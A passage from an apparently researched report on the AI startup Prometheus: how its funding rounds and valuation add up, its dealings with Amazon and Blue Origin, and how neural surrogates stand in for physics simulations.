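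### A price without a lead investor

Bezos and Bajaj led the fundraising themselves, according to the Financial Times. No lead investor negotiated the price. Bezos and Bajaj presumably proposed it, and each investor decided whether to pay it.

Bezos, who had backed the Series A, also invested in the round announced in June, according to GeekWire's *Bezos AI startup Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (2026). A founder who keeps buying shares is risking money, which is a sign of confidence in the company but a much weaker sign that the price is right. If Bezos already owned 30% of the shares (an invented figure), raising the pre-money valuation from $20 billion to $28 billion would add $2.4 billion to the paper value of his holding. An outside lead investor has the opposite interest, because a lower price gets it more shares for the same money.

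The $38 billion valuation is weaker evidence of what Prometheus was worth than a price negotiated by an outside lead investor would be. Several large institutions agreed to invest at that valuation and could have declined, but no report identifies an investor that tried to lower it.

### Whether the $10 billion included the first $6.2 billion

Many outlets added the April round to the $6.2 billion of November 2025. eWeek's *Jeff Bezos’ AI Startup Nears $10B Funding Deal at $38B Valuation* (2026) thought the total could pass $16 billion, and Chowdhry gave the same total once the round had reportedly closed. But if the $10 billion already included November's money, only $3.8 billion of it was new. The difference is large:

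| | All $10 billion is new | $3.8 billion is new |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money valuation | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $28 billion | $34.2 billion |
| Share of the company that the new money buys | 26% | 10% |
| Total raised since November | $16.2 billion | $10 billion |

In the second case, everyone in the round may have paid the same price per share, some in November and others in April. The $6.2 billion would then have bought about 16% of the company and the $3.8 billion another 10%. The total would be 26%, as in the first case, but much of it would belong to Bezos and the other early backers instead of to newcomers.

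The Financial Times reported fairly clearly, in the text that OODA Loop carries, that the deal "includes an initial $6.2bn raised in November" and that the company had extended it because of demand. The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos nears $10 billion funding round for AI lab "Project Prometheus"* also took the story to mean that a single round had started at $6.2 billion and grown. The Reuters and Bloomberg summaries left out the sentence about the November money and described the money as "new" or "fresh", which probably explains why so many outlets added the two sums. Neither eWeek nor Chowdhry gave a source for the total.

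The newspaper's sources may still have been wrong, or may have described two rounds as one. In June, Axios and GeekWire treated the $6.2 billion as a completed Series A and the $12 billion as a separate Series B. If April's $10 billion was an early count of that Series B, all of it was new money. The valuations also suggest this. If the $12 billion was all new money, the company was worth $29 billion before the investment. That is close to the $28 billion in the first column, while the figure in the second column would mean that Prometheus had lost about $5 billion in value since April.

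On balance, the outlets that added the sums misreported the Financial Times story but may have ended up closer to the truth.

### Why banks and asset managers

Prometheus sought out private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds with large holdings in physical industries, rather than the venture capital firms that usually fund young technology companies, according to Sacra's *Prometheus funded like industrial buildout*. Of the investors named so far, Sacra counts only DST Global and Arch as typical Silicon Valley backers. It argues that Prometheus is raising money more like an industrial project than a software start-up, from institutions used to paying for factories and waiting years for a return.

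One reason is the size of the round. A $2 billion venture fund that puts at most a tenth of its money into any one company can invest $200 million, so Prometheus would need fifty such funds to raise $10 billion. A sovereign wealth fund or a large asset manager can supply several times as much as one of these funds in a single payment.

Another is time. A venture fund normally has to sell its holdings and return the money to its investors after about ten years, while a sovereign wealth fund has no such deadline. A new jet engine also takes about ten years to develop today, so even if Prometheus's tools work, a venture fund might have to sell before many customers had finished a product with them.

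Any of these institutions could also introduce Prometheus to customers. JPMorgan lends to manufacturers, BlackRock's funds own shares in most of the large listed ones, and private equity firms own some outright. A bank could also arrange loans for the separate holding company if it makes acquisitions. Bajaj evidently wants more than money from investors. IBTimes UK's *10X Bigger Than Amazon* reports that he said Prometheus will keep looking for investors interested in improving manufacturing.

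Sacra's argument goes beyond what the list of investors supports, however. The list contains no sovereign wealth fund or private equity firm, only institutions that the company reportedly approached. AI companies that have nothing to do with factories also raise money from the same kinds of investors. Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 included the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar and funds affiliated with BlackRock. Any company that wants $10 billion has to go to the few institutions that have it, so the size of the round explains most of the mix of investors.

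### Their own money or their clients'

JPMorgan and BlackRock could have invested in two quite different ways, and no report specifies which they chose.

BlackRock, an asset manager, charges a fee to invest money for pension funds, insurers and private savers. Its stake in Prometheus therefore most likely belongs to one or more of the funds it manages, and its clients would bear most of any loss.

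It is harder to guess whether JPMorgan invested its own money or its clients'. It also manages clients' money, and its private bank offers wealthy customers shares in private companies. But in October 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $10 billion of its own capital in companies important to American security and supply chains, including in advanced manufacturing. Bezos sits on the programme's outside advisory council. Prometheus would fit the programme well, though neither company has linked the investment to it.

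A bank's participation would be stronger evidence that $38 billion was a fair price if the bank put its own capital at risk, because its shareholders would lose money if it was wrong. A bank that places the shares with clients collects fees either way, and it also strengthens its relationship with one of the richest people in the world, who may need a bank for much larger deals.

### What could justify $38 billion

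Chowdhry pointed out in April that Prometheus had released no products, published no research and earned no revenue. Investors therefore could not value it in the usual way, as a multiple of revenue or profit. The valuation comes to more than $300 million for each of the company's 120 employees, but it includes at least $10 billion that investors had put in since November.

Another method is to list possible futures, give each a probability and work backwards. The following assumptions are invented, and an investor could reasonably change any of them:

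- There is a 60% chance that Prometheus fails and is worth nothing in ten years.
- There is a 30% chance that it becomes a large engineering software company worth $100 billion.
- There is a 10% chance that it changes how most complicated products are made and is worth $1 trillion.
- Prometheus needs more money along the way, and later investors end up with a quarter of the company.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year.

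The average outcome is 0.3 × $100 billion + 0.1 × $1 trillion = $130 billion. Today's shareholders would own three quarters of that, or $97.5 billion. At 10% a year, money grows about 2.59 times in ten years, so $97.5 billion in 2036 is worth about $38 billion in 2026.

Venture investors often look for returns of 30% a year or more, partly to make up for the companies in their portfolio that fail. The 60% chance of failure already accounts for this, so using 30% would count it twice. A return of 15% might still be reasonable, because a company like this is likely to do badly when the rest of the market does.

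I chose the assumptions to arrive at the reported price, so the match proves nothing.

 The more useful result is how quickly the value falls when the chance of the $1 trillion outcome does. This table keeps the $100 billion outcome at 30% and moves the rest to failure:

| Chance of the $1 trillion outcome | Value today at 10% a year | Value today at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $38 billion | $24 billion |
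| 5% | $23 billion | $15 billion |
| 2% | $14 billion | $9 billion |

Becoming a successful engineering software company would therefore not be nearly enough to justify the price. On these assumptions, a 30% chance of that outcome is worth less than $9 billion today, and the rest of the price depends on a small chance that the company becomes far bigger.

A company valued at twenty times its annual profit would need to earn about $50 billion a year to be worth $1 trillion. If it kept a third of its revenue as profit, it would need annual sales of $150 billion. Chowdhry cites a forecast that the market for AI in manufacturing will reach $155 billion in 2030, and puts the total market in global manufacturing at $16.8 trillion. Prometheus would need sales equal to nearly all of the forecast AI market, or less than 1% of the global manufacturing market.

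Most of the $16.8 trillion in the second comparison, which supporters prefer, pays for things like factory wages and machinery, which design software does not replace. The first comparison may be too strict, because good tools could create demand that a forecast based on today's products misses, and 2036 is six years after 2030. Prometheus could conceivably be worth a trillion dollars, but it would probably have to take a share of its customers' gains instead of just charging for software. That may be one reason the founders are interested in owning parts of manufacturers.

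### Other AI companies without products

Like Prometheus, other AI companies reached high valuations before they had anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reportedly had about 20 employees when it raised $2 billion in the spring of 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July. In March 2026 AMI Labs, which Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun founded to build world models, raised just over $1 billion.

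The last column below subtracts all the money each company had raised by then from its valuation, which leaves roughly what investors were paying for its people and plans. The calculation treats the valuations as post-money and ignores money already spent.

| Company | Date | Raised in the round | Valuation | Valuation minus money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | $29 billion |
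| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Prometheus, if all $10 billion is new | April 2026 | $10 billion | $38 billion | $22 billion |
| Prometheus, if $3.8 billion is new | April 2026 | $3.8 billion | $38 billion | $28 billion |

By this measure Prometheus was expensive, but investors had valued Safe Superintelligence's people and plans slightly higher a year earlier, although that company was much smaller and had said it would not sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligence. The gap between Prometheus and AMI Labs is harder to explain, since both were new, worked on AI for the physical world, and raised money within weeks of each other.

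Valuations can also rise quickly after an initial investment. Fortune noted that by November 2025 Thinking Machines was reportedly seeking about $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion or more, four times its July valuation. The company had released its first product, a service for customising AI models, only the month before.

These comparisons show that $38 billion was within the normal range for the time. But the same boom produced all of these prices, and the same few institutions often paid them, so the comparisons can't show that the range was sensible.

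### Bezos's name and the fear of missing out

The lack of detail about Prometheus leaves Bezos open to the criticism that he is using his clout to get institutions to throw money at AI for fear of missing out, as Hoffman put it. Decent circumstantial evidence supports this. AI start-ups took in $242 billion of venture capital in the first quarter of 2026, roughly 80% of the world total, according to Crunchbase figures cited by Chowdhry. Days before the Prometheus story, Amazon had committed up to $25 billion more to Anthropic, The Next Web noted. An institution that had missed the early rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have seen Prometheus as another chance.

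Bezos's growing involvement also coincided with the jump from about $2 billion in Bajaj's offer letter to a much larger Series A. The plan may have grown for technical reasons as well, but the company had shown the public nothing to explain the increase.

Paying more because of Bezos can still be rational. He can recruit people who would turn down an unknown founder, get a meeting with the head of any manufacturer, and keep the company going through a bad year with his own money. He can also compete for computing power, which he told Hoffman is "absolutely" in short supply. These advantages make success more likely, and in the calculation above, raising the chance of the $1 trillion outcome from 5% to 10% adds about $14 billion to the company's value. Investors who thought Bezos made that much difference could justify a large premium.

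But Bezos's record is in online retail, cloud computing and rockets. The founders of the other three companies in the table were leading AI researchers, and investors in Prometheus have to trust that Bezos and Bajaj can hire and manage such researchers.

JPMorgan and BlackRock have not publicly explained why they invested. The Next Web suggested that scarce data was part of the attraction, since a company that gathers enough private manufacturing records would be hard to copy. The founders' remarks don't support this very well. Bajaj told Hoffman that Prometheus creates most of its data itself, which a rival with enough computers and engineers could also do. When Hoffman asked whether the data was proprietary, Bezos replied that the work was so difficult that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats". If he is right, the difficulty and cost of the work protect Prometheus from rivals, and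 the $10 billion is a large part of its advantage.

Prometheus has not published the terms of the round, but the April investors may have the usual right to get their money back first in a sale, which would make the investment safer than the headline price suggests. Suppose that all $10 billion was new money and that another company later bought Prometheus for $19 billion, half the April valuation. With that right, the April investors could recover their full $10 billion, rather than the $5 billion their 26% stake would otherwise bring. An investor with this protection can accept a valuation it considers too high, because it loses money only if the company does very badly.

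Large institutions can also afford to lose money on an investment. BlackRock manages more than $13 trillion, so a $500 million investment would be less than 0.004% of that. An investor of that size can accept a probable loss if the possible gain is large enough, and missing the next Amazon might be more embarrassing than losing the money. BlackRock's decision to invest is evidence that Prometheus has some chance of becoming enormous, but not that anyone at BlackRock would have paid $38 billion for the whole company.

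## The $12 billion announcement of June 2026 and the total raised

On 11 June 2026, seven weeks after the reported April closing, Prometheus announced that it had raised a $12 billion Series B at a valuation of about $41 billion. Axios named the investors as JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global, Arch Venture Partners and Bezos. It also reported that the company had about 150 employees and had dropped "Project" from its name. Before the announcement, nearly everything known about the company's funding had come from unnamed sources.

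The founders gave interviews to Axios, Semafor and CNBC to go with the announcement, but did not say how much each investor had put in or on what terms. Bezos told CNBC that it was too early to think about a stock market listing and that he was not thinking about a Series C "quite yet". When David Faber asked what progress justified so much capital, Bezos mentioned internal benchmarks in which some simulations ran much faster than with traditional techniques, but gave no numbers. He said early products would come but would not say when.

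Both men avoided promising too much. Bajaj put the physical economy at $70 trillion, or 60% of the world's output, and called Prometheus "one small company" within it. Bezos said it was "not a done deal".

### Why the founders started talking

Bezos had first described the company in detail three weeks earlier, on 20 May, when he interrupted Andrew Ross Sorkin to say it was not about robotics. He described the artificial general engineer, but said it was too early to say much.

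Sorkin's mistake was common. According to GeekWire (2026), the story that Prometheus was a robotics company came partly from reporters who had studied the LinkedIn profiles of its hires. Those profiles are weak evidence, because people who have trained neural networks for robots can apply the same skills to other work. Bezos's investments probably made the story more believable, since he has also backed two robotics companies, Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI, as Hoskins noted.

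In June Bezos said the founders were speaking because the story was "kind of leaking out". People get curious when a company raises this much money, he said, and if it leaves a complete void "they'll fill it with nonsense". He denied that Prometheus was secretive and said it had just been busy.

This is believable, although the founders had left the robot story uncorrected for six months. They probably had other reasons too. Prometheus would eventually have to tell engineers what its tools were for if it wanted to sell to them, and makers of factory robots, who are possible customers, might have mistaken it for a competitor.

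### Adding up the rounds

Lichtenberg (2025) and others reported $6.2 billion in November 2025. The reports in April were of $10 billion, and the company announced $12 billion in June. At the Semafor conference in November 2026, Bezos put the total raised so far at about $14.5 billion, according to 宇航猿. No way of simply adding the rounds gives that figure:

| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| November, April and June | $28.2 billion |
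| November and June | $18.2 billion |
| November and April (Sacra's total) | $16.2 billion |
| The total attributed to Bezos in November 2026 | about $14.5 billion |
| June alone, if it included everything earlier | $12 billion |

The largest total is almost certainly wrong. If April and June had been separate rounds, the company's valuation would have fallen from $38 billion in April to $29 billion just before the June investment. No report mentions such a fall, which would have been almost a quarter in seven weeks, during a boom.

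The figures make more sense if the June announcement describes the April round after more investors had joined. Buyers in one round normally pay the same price per share, so the pre-money valuation should have stayed the same. It was about $28 billion in April and $29 billion in June. The difference may just be rounding. With every published figure rounded to the nearest billion, the April valuation could be from $27 billion to $29 billion and the June one from $28 billion to $30 billion. Late investors may also have paid slightly more.

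The financing reported in April and the round announced in June were probably the same round, but the company has never said so. Faber introduced the founders by saying that Prometheus was "raising its Series B round to $12 billion", which suggests that the round had been smaller before, though people speak loosely on live television. Hoskins, writing for Bloomberg, said that the agency had "previously reported details of the financing and participants". JPMorgan and BlackRock, the two investors named in April, were both on the June list.

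Counting the April and June figures as one round gives a total of $18.2 billion, which is $3.7 billion more than Bezos's reported total of $14.5 billion. 宇航猿 offers the partial explanation that the $12 billion included some earlier funding arrangements. If those arrangements came to $3.7 billion, only $8.3 billion of the Series B was new, and adding the earlier $6.2 billion gives $14.5 billion. This match isn't evidence for the explanation, because $3.7 billion is just the amount needed to make the totals agree.

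Some of the money could have been counted twice in an ordinary way. Suppose the early backers promised $6.2 billion in 2025 but paid only $2.5 billion at first, then put the remaining $3.7 billion into the Series B instead. Newspapers would have counted that $3.7 billion in November, when it was promised, and the company would have counted it again in June, when it was paid. A convertible note, which is a loan that turns into shares at the next round, has a similar effect, because the same dollars can appear first as early funding and then as part of the Series B.

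Alternatively, the two rounds may total $18.2 billion, but investors have not yet paid all of it. Bezos's figure, which 宇航猿 describes as the amount "actually" raised, would then be the cash received by November, with $3.7 billion still to come. Or the original $6.2 billion figure may have been wrong. It came from unnamed sources, and Bezos and Bajaj have not broken it down in public.

The Financial Times's account, in which the $10 billion already included all of November's money, fits less well. It would put the total after June at $12 billion plus whatever small amount of seed money the company raised. That leaves roughly $2.5 billion unexplained, and nobody has reported a later round.

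The company has most likely received about $14.5 billion in total, and at most $18.2 billion. The lower figure depends on one article's account of an onstage conversation, and a speaker could easily have been rounding.

### Computing power and training data

Bezos told CNBC that computing was "a big chunk" of the funding and that creating training data was another very expensive investment. Salaries can't explain why a company of this size needs so much money. Even if its 250 employees cost an average of $2 million a year each, a hypothetical and generous figure, the total would be $500 million a year.

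The two costs overlap because Prometheus makes much of its training data by simulation. It needs computing power to produce the examples and more to train a network on them. A company that trains on text from the internet can skip most of the first step.

Hoffman reported that Prometheus runs a large cluster of its own GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and also buys capacity from other providers. Owning chips is usually cheaper if they are busy day and night for years. Renting costs more per hour, but the company can stop when a project ends and isn't left with old chips when faster ones arrive. In June Bezos said that Prometheus had enough computing power for the moment but would need more, and that it had several suppliers because "you get it where you can".

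Neither founder has given the size of the cluster or its price. A remark Bezos made to CNBC in May allows a rough estimate of what a billion dollars buys. He said that data centres on Earth typically spend less than 15% of their total cost of ownership on energy. The other numbers here are assumptions:

- A billion dollars of total cost includes at most $150 million for energy.
- At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, $150 million pays for about 43 megawatts running continuously for five years.
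- A current AI chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws about 2 kilowatts.

That gives a maximum of about 21,000 chips, bought, housed and run for five years. If the chips are so expensive that energy is only 8% of the cost, the number falls to about 11,000. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, a billion dollars would pay for about 28,500 chips for one year, or 5,700 for five.

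On the same assumptions, if Prometheus spent half of $14.5 billion on its own machines, it could have 80,000 to 150,000 chips. Colossus, the xAI supercomputer that Kyle Kosic worked on before joining Prometheus, started in 2024 with about 100,000 older chips. Prometheus has therefore raised about the right amount to build a cluster in the same class as those of the large AI laboratories, and far more than it would need just to write a better CAD program. The uncertain $3.7 billion would pay for another 40,000 to 80,000 chips.

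Some of the money goes on buildings. In August 2026 Prometheus leased about 9,300 square metres of factory space at the former American Steel site in West Oakland, across the bay from its headquarters. 宇航猿 reported that the site's heavy industrial power supply attracted the company. That supply could run machine tools, furnaces and test rigs as well as computers, and the company has not said which it plans to use there. A workshop would make sense, because the company has to check its simulations against real parts. The rent is presumably far less than the cost of the chips.

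### Dealings with Amazon

Neither Amazon nor Blue Origin has a corporate tie to Prometheus. Bezos told Axios that the work "deserves a dedicated team that is obsessed with this one thing". He had given Sorkin a similar answer in May when asked whether he had considered putting it inside one of his other companies.

Prometheus and Amazon are separate companies, but they do business with each other. When Faber asked about Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, Bezos said it was easy to imagine Prometheus as a customer and that the relationship "would be arm's length". Bajaj then confirmed that AWS was already one of Prometheus's suppliers. In an arm's-length deal, each side bargains as it would with a stranger, so Prometheus should pay what any similar customer would.

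Bezos could gain personally if AWS gave Prometheus a discount. Suppose he owns about 8% of Amazon, which is roughly accurate, and 30% of Prometheus, which is a made-up figure. If the discount were $100 million, his share of Amazon's loss would be $8 million and his share of Prometheus's gain would be $30 million. He would be $22 million better off, while Amazon's other shareholders would be $92 million worse off. Someone other than Bezos should therefore approve the price, though this doesn't mean he has asked for a discount.

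When chips are scarce, priority access to them may be worth more than a discount, and it is much harder to detect in the accounts than a price. Prometheus has a strong rival for that access in Anthropic, which committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in return for Amazon's April investment, according to 宇航猿. If AWS ever has to choose which of the two gets a new block of chips, Amazon will have ties to both, because its executive chairman, Bezos, runs Prometheus and it owns part of Anthropic.

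Amazon might be a customer too. Bezos described setting up data centres as a kind of manufacturing and said that Amazon, or any other large cloud company, could use Prometheus's tools to improve its own. Microsoft or Google might hesitate to load a new data centre's design into software from a company that Amazon's executive chairman runs. Like the valve maker, they might worry about sharing data with a rival's owner, and their rivals are much bigger and watch each other closely.

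Directors of American companies generally may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company. Bezos told CNBC that he spends a lot of time on AI at Amazon, and AWS already rents computers to engineers who run simulations, so an Amazon shareholder could also ask why Amazon didn't get the chance to build Prometheus's tools. Amazon's board may have considered the idea and declined, or the project may have begun with Bajaj at Foresite Labs and never been Amazon's to take. Neither Amazon nor Prometheus has published anything on this.

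Amazon's shareholders have objected to Bezos's other interests before. In 2023 a pension fund sued him and Amazon's board over contracts to launch the company's internet satellites. It alleged that the directors had approved billions of dollars of business for Blue Origin and other rocket companies without properly considering SpaceX. Amazon rejected the claims. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose significant transactions in which a director has a material interest, so Amazon's annual filings may eventually show how much Prometheus pays AWS. Prometheus is private, so it doesn't have to publish those payments itself.

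### Dealings with Blue Origin

Blue Origin is a more natural partner, since it designs and builds complicated machines. Bezos said in May that the tools would help companies like Blue Origin "immensely", and by November Blue Origin was privately testing them on two projects, 宇航猿 reported. Prometheus gets a demanding early user whose engineers can say bluntly what doesn't work, without the months a new software company would normally have to spend persuading a rocket maker to work with it.

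Blue Origin's approval will be worth less as a recommendation for the same reason. An outside manufacturer that adopts new design software risks its own money and schedule, and can drop the product if it disappoints. Managers at Blue Origin know that their founder now spends most of his working time on Prometheus. They may still judge the software honestly, but a buyer at another aerospace company would be sensible to wait for the opinion of a customer with no connection to Bezos.

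Bezos has paid for Blue Origin himself, so if it tested the software without charge or lent Prometheus some engineers, the cost was his. Prometheus now has outside shareholders, who would benefit from such favours. In the May interview Bezos said that Blue Origin was also considering outside investors. If it takes them, both companies will have outside shareholders, and the terms of every deal between them will need proper negotiation.

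Export rules would also complicate training on Blue Origin's design data. The United States restricts the export of rocket technology, and giving technical details to a foreign engineer can count as an export. Prometheus has teams in London and Zurich, so it would have to keep much of that data away from some of its own staff or get government permission to share it.

Bezos's attention is limited too. Eight days after he told Sorkin about the artificial general engineer, a Blue Origin New Glenn rocket exploded during a launch-pad test in Florida.

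Blue Origin had to rebuild a launch site after the accident, which GeekWire placed in late May. In the June interview about Prometheus, Bezos also answered questions about the accident and said Blue Origin would fly again before the end of the year. Dave Limp runs Blue Origin day to day, and Bajaj can run Prometheus when Bezos is busy elsewhere, but investors who paid extra for Bezos's involvement get only part of his time because he also works on Blue Origin and Amazon.

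## How a neural network can stand in for a physics simulation

Prometheus has not published the design of its models. 宇航猿 reported in November 2026 that they include neural surrogates and a single multiphysics model, but did not give the type of network, the amount of training data or the size of the errors. The founders have been no more specific. Bajaj told CNBC in June that engineering involves three-dimensional forces and fields that change over time, and that this had required new approaches to AI. Other groups have published many results on surrogates, which give a fair idea of what the method can do and where it fails.

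### How a solver works

Heat spreading along a metal rod is about the simplest case. The temperature T depends on the position x and the time t, and it follows the heat equation:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

The left side is how fast the temperature at a point is changing. The right side compares the point with its surroundings and multiplies the difference by α, a property of the material that is higher for aluminium than for steel. So a point colder than its surroundings warms up, and a hotter one cools down. An equation like this, which relates rates of change in space and time, is a partial differential equation. Other partial differential equations describe airflow, stress and electromagnetic fields.

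A solver cuts the rod into cells and stores one temperature for each. It then moves forward in short time steps, and at every step it updates each cell:

new T = T + r × (T on the left − 2T + T on the right)

Here r is α times the length of the time step, divided by the square of the cell's width. Suppose r is 0.25, a cell and its left neighbour are at 20 °C, and its right neighbour is at 100 °C. The cell's new temperature is 20 + 0.25 × (20 − 40 + 100) = 40 °C. The solver does this for every cell, then repeats the process from the new temperatures. The engineer has to supply the starting temperatures and the boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the edges, such as one end staying at 100 °C.

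Smaller cells give a more accurate answer, but the amount of computation rises steeply. In this scheme r must stay below 0.5 or the temperatures start to swing wildly, so cells half as wide need time steps a quarter as long. In a solid block there are also eight times as many cells, so the solver does 32 times the work, and at best the error falls to a quarter of what it was. More elaborate schemes can take longer steps, but they have to solve a large set of simultaneous equations at each one.

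Airflow is harder to simulate because moving air carries its own motion and breaks up into eddies of many sizes. A common shortcut is to compute only the average flow, using a simplified model of the turbulence, and to correct the result repeatedly until it barely changes. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) did this for six car shapes with OpenFOAM, a free solver common in industry. The core-hours below are the running time multiplied by the number of processor cores.

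| Cells | Rounds of correction | Running time | Core-hours | Average error in surface pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 million | 7,000 | 107 minutes on 256 cores | 458 | Used as the reference |
| 22.4 million | 2,000 | 31 minutes on 256 cores | 132 | 12% |
| 3.0 million | 1,000 | 15 minutes on 32 cores | 8 | 18% |
| 0.4 million | 1,000 | 9 minutes on 4 cores | 0.6 | 26% |

Cutting the error from 26% to 12% took more than 200 times as much computing. Even the reference run only approximates a real car, because its turbulence model is simplified.

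Multiphysics simulation, which covers effects that change one another, like heat and leakage in the fuel valve, takes even more computing time. One common method runs a separate solver for each effect, passes the results between solvers, and repeats until the results are consistent. If three solvers take two hours each per round and need five rounds, the job takes 30 hours. The effects also happen at very different speeds. A pressure wave crosses the valve in less than a thousandth of a second, while the housing may take minutes to warm up, so a simulation that follows both in full needs an enormous number of steps. According to 宇航猿, Bajaj's example was the radio module in a phone, which nobody can package properly without handling heat, mechanical stress and electromagnetism together.

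### Training a surrogate

A surrogate predicts the answer directly from the problem, without computing the cells and steps. To build one for car aerodynamics, a team first runs a solver on many different cars. Each run becomes a training example with an input and an output.

The input describes the problem. Huang and Stuart gave their network between 10,000 and 40,000 points on the car's surface, each with three numbers for its position and three for the direction the surface faces there. A surrogate for the valve would also need the material and the boundary conditions, such as the fuel's temperature and pressure. The output is a field, meaning a value at every point. For the cars, it was the pressure on the surface.

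At first the network's predictions are useless. The training program compares each one with the solver's result, works out which way to nudge the network's internal numbers to bring the two closer, and repeats this many thousands of times. It needs a single measure of how wrong the network is, which researchers call the loss. Huang and Stuart used the average relative error over all N training examples:

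loss = (1/N) × Σ ‖solver's field − predicted field‖ / ‖solver's field‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a field. One way to measure size is to square all the values, add them and take the square root. Suppose the solver finds pressures of 30, 40 and 0 at three points and the network predicts 33, 36 and 0. The solver's field has a size of 50 and the differences have a size of 5, so the relative error is 10%. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100%.

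A low average error can hide a large error in one place. A stress field with a relative error of 5% could be wrong by 40% at the corner where a crack would start, and that corner may be the reason for running the simulation. Averages over many shapes have the same problem. Huang and Stuart found moderate errors for most of their cars but much larger ones for a few, and the worst was for a fairly tall vehicle with sharp pressure changes over the bonnet. Checking the network's output against the flow equations could not have revealed the problem, because the equations need the flow in all the surrounding air and the network makes predictions only for the car's surface.

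The training examples also limit what the network can predict. *CarBench* (2025), a standard test for car surrogates, uses 8,150 simulations, all at the same wind speed. A network trained on them has no basis for predicting what happens at another speed. A surrogate that learns only from a solver also cannot be expected to correct the solver's errors.

### Using the equations as training data

Since solver runs are expensive, some researchers train the network on the equation itself. For the rod, the network takes a position and a time and returns a temperature. The training program picks points at random and computes ∂T/∂t − α ∂²T/∂x² for the network's output. A correct solution gives zero everywhere, so anything else counts as an error. *FFV-PINN* (2026) sets out the usual loss for such a physics-informed neural network:

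L = λ₁ × (equation error) + λ₂ × (error in the starting state) + λ₃ × (error at the boundary)

The weights λ are hard to choose. If the first weight is too large, the network can predict the same temperature everywhere, which satisfies the heat equation exactly but is wrong at the hot end of the rod.

In this basic form the network doesn't need a solver, but it solves only one problem, so the engineer has to retrain it after changing the shape. Training is also less dependable than running a conventional solver. The review *Artificial intelligence for partial differential equations in computational mechanics* (2024) explains that a conventional program solves a linearised system of equations, while training is a non-convex optimisation, a search that can get stuck in a poor answer. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports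 that physics-informed networks are orders of magnitude slower than standard solvers and often fail to reach a reasonable answer at all.

The equations are more useful as a supplement to solver data. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) cites work in which adding a physics-informed loss reduced the number of simulations a surrogate needed. That would be a direct saving for a company that makes most of its own training data.

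### Neural operators and transformers

An ordinary neural network turns a fixed list of numbers into another fixed list. A neural operator is a network designed to turn one field into another, such as the heat conductivity at every point of a part into the temperature at every point, whatever grid the engineer happens to use. The best-known kind comes from *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020). It stacks several layers of this form:

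new v(x) = σ( W v(x) + b + F⁻¹[ R · F(v) ](x) )

The field v(x) holds a list of numbers for each point x, 64 of them in Huang and Stuart's version. F, the Fourier transform, splits the field into waves of different lengths. R multiplies each of the longer waves by its own table of learned numbers and drops the shortest ones. F⁻¹ puts the waves back together. These steps let every point affect every other point at once. W and b, also learned, act on each point separately, and σ is a fixed curve that lets the stacked layers represent more than a simple weighted sum.

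The heat equation shows why waves are a sensible choice. If a temperature pattern on a ring-shaped rod is a pure wave, it keeps its shape and only shrinks in height. In the time a single wave around the ring takes to halve, a pattern with two waves shrinks to 1/16 of its height and one with three shrinks to 1/512. Multiplying each wave by the right number therefore solves the equation exactly in one step, and the short waves soon matter little. Airflow has no such simple solution, so the network needs several layers and thousands of examples. Dropping short waves also causes larger errors where the field has sharp edges, such as the shock wave on a fast aircraft's wing.

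The 2020 paper showed that a network trained on a coarse grid could make predictions on a finer one, which would be valuable because coarse simulations require much less computation. This works for some problems but can't work in general. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) proves an impossibility result and demonstrates failures on an equation whose solutions develop steep fronts. Coarse training data may contain no information about details smaller than the grid's cells.

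The fast version of the Fourier transform needs a regular grid, and the shape of a car or a valve doesn't fit one. Many recent surrogates instead use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer lets each point on the mesh take in information from the others, and learns how much weight to give to each. Comparing each of 100,000 points with all the others would take about 10 billion comparisons, so Transolver, a widely used design, first pools points in a similar physical state into a small number of groups. The groups exchange information and pass the result back to their points.

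### When a surrogate pays for itself

The solver runs and the training all have to happen before the surrogate answers its first question. Huang and Stuart write the total cost of each method over its working life as a simple sum. Setting the two sums equal gives the number of designs at which the surrogate breaks even:

(cost of training data + cost of training) / (cost of one simulation − cost of one prediction)

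Suppose a team runs 1,000 simulations of 20 hours each, training takes 2,000 hours, and a prediction takes almost no time. The team uses 22,000 hours up front and saves 20 hours on each design, so the surrogate starts to save time overall after about 1,100 designs. This counts an hour of simulation and an hour of training as equal, although they usually run on different machines.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

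| Assumption | Designs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| As above | 1,100 |
| The company already has the 1,000 simulations on file | 100 |
| Engineers check one design in ten with the solver | about 1,220 |
| A coarser 2-hour simulation would be as accurate as the surrogate | 11,000 |

Checking takes little effort, so a team has no good reason to skip it. The last row is the dangerous case because a team can easily compare its surrogate with the 20-hour simulation without checking whether a 2-hour one would be good enough.

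The valve project in the earlier example needed twenty rounds of simulation. On these figures, its surrogate would break even after 55 such projects, if one network could serve them all. A company that designs a few valves a year would have little reason to build its own. Prometheus could spread the cost over many customers, and the case for building a model gets stronger as it covers a wider range of products.

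A surrogate may be worth having before it breaks even. The team can run its 1,000 simulations in parallel over a few weeks. Afterwards, an engineer can get an answer in seconds, fast enough to test an idea while still thinking about it. That speed also makes it practical to search through thousands of designs automatically.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar shapes

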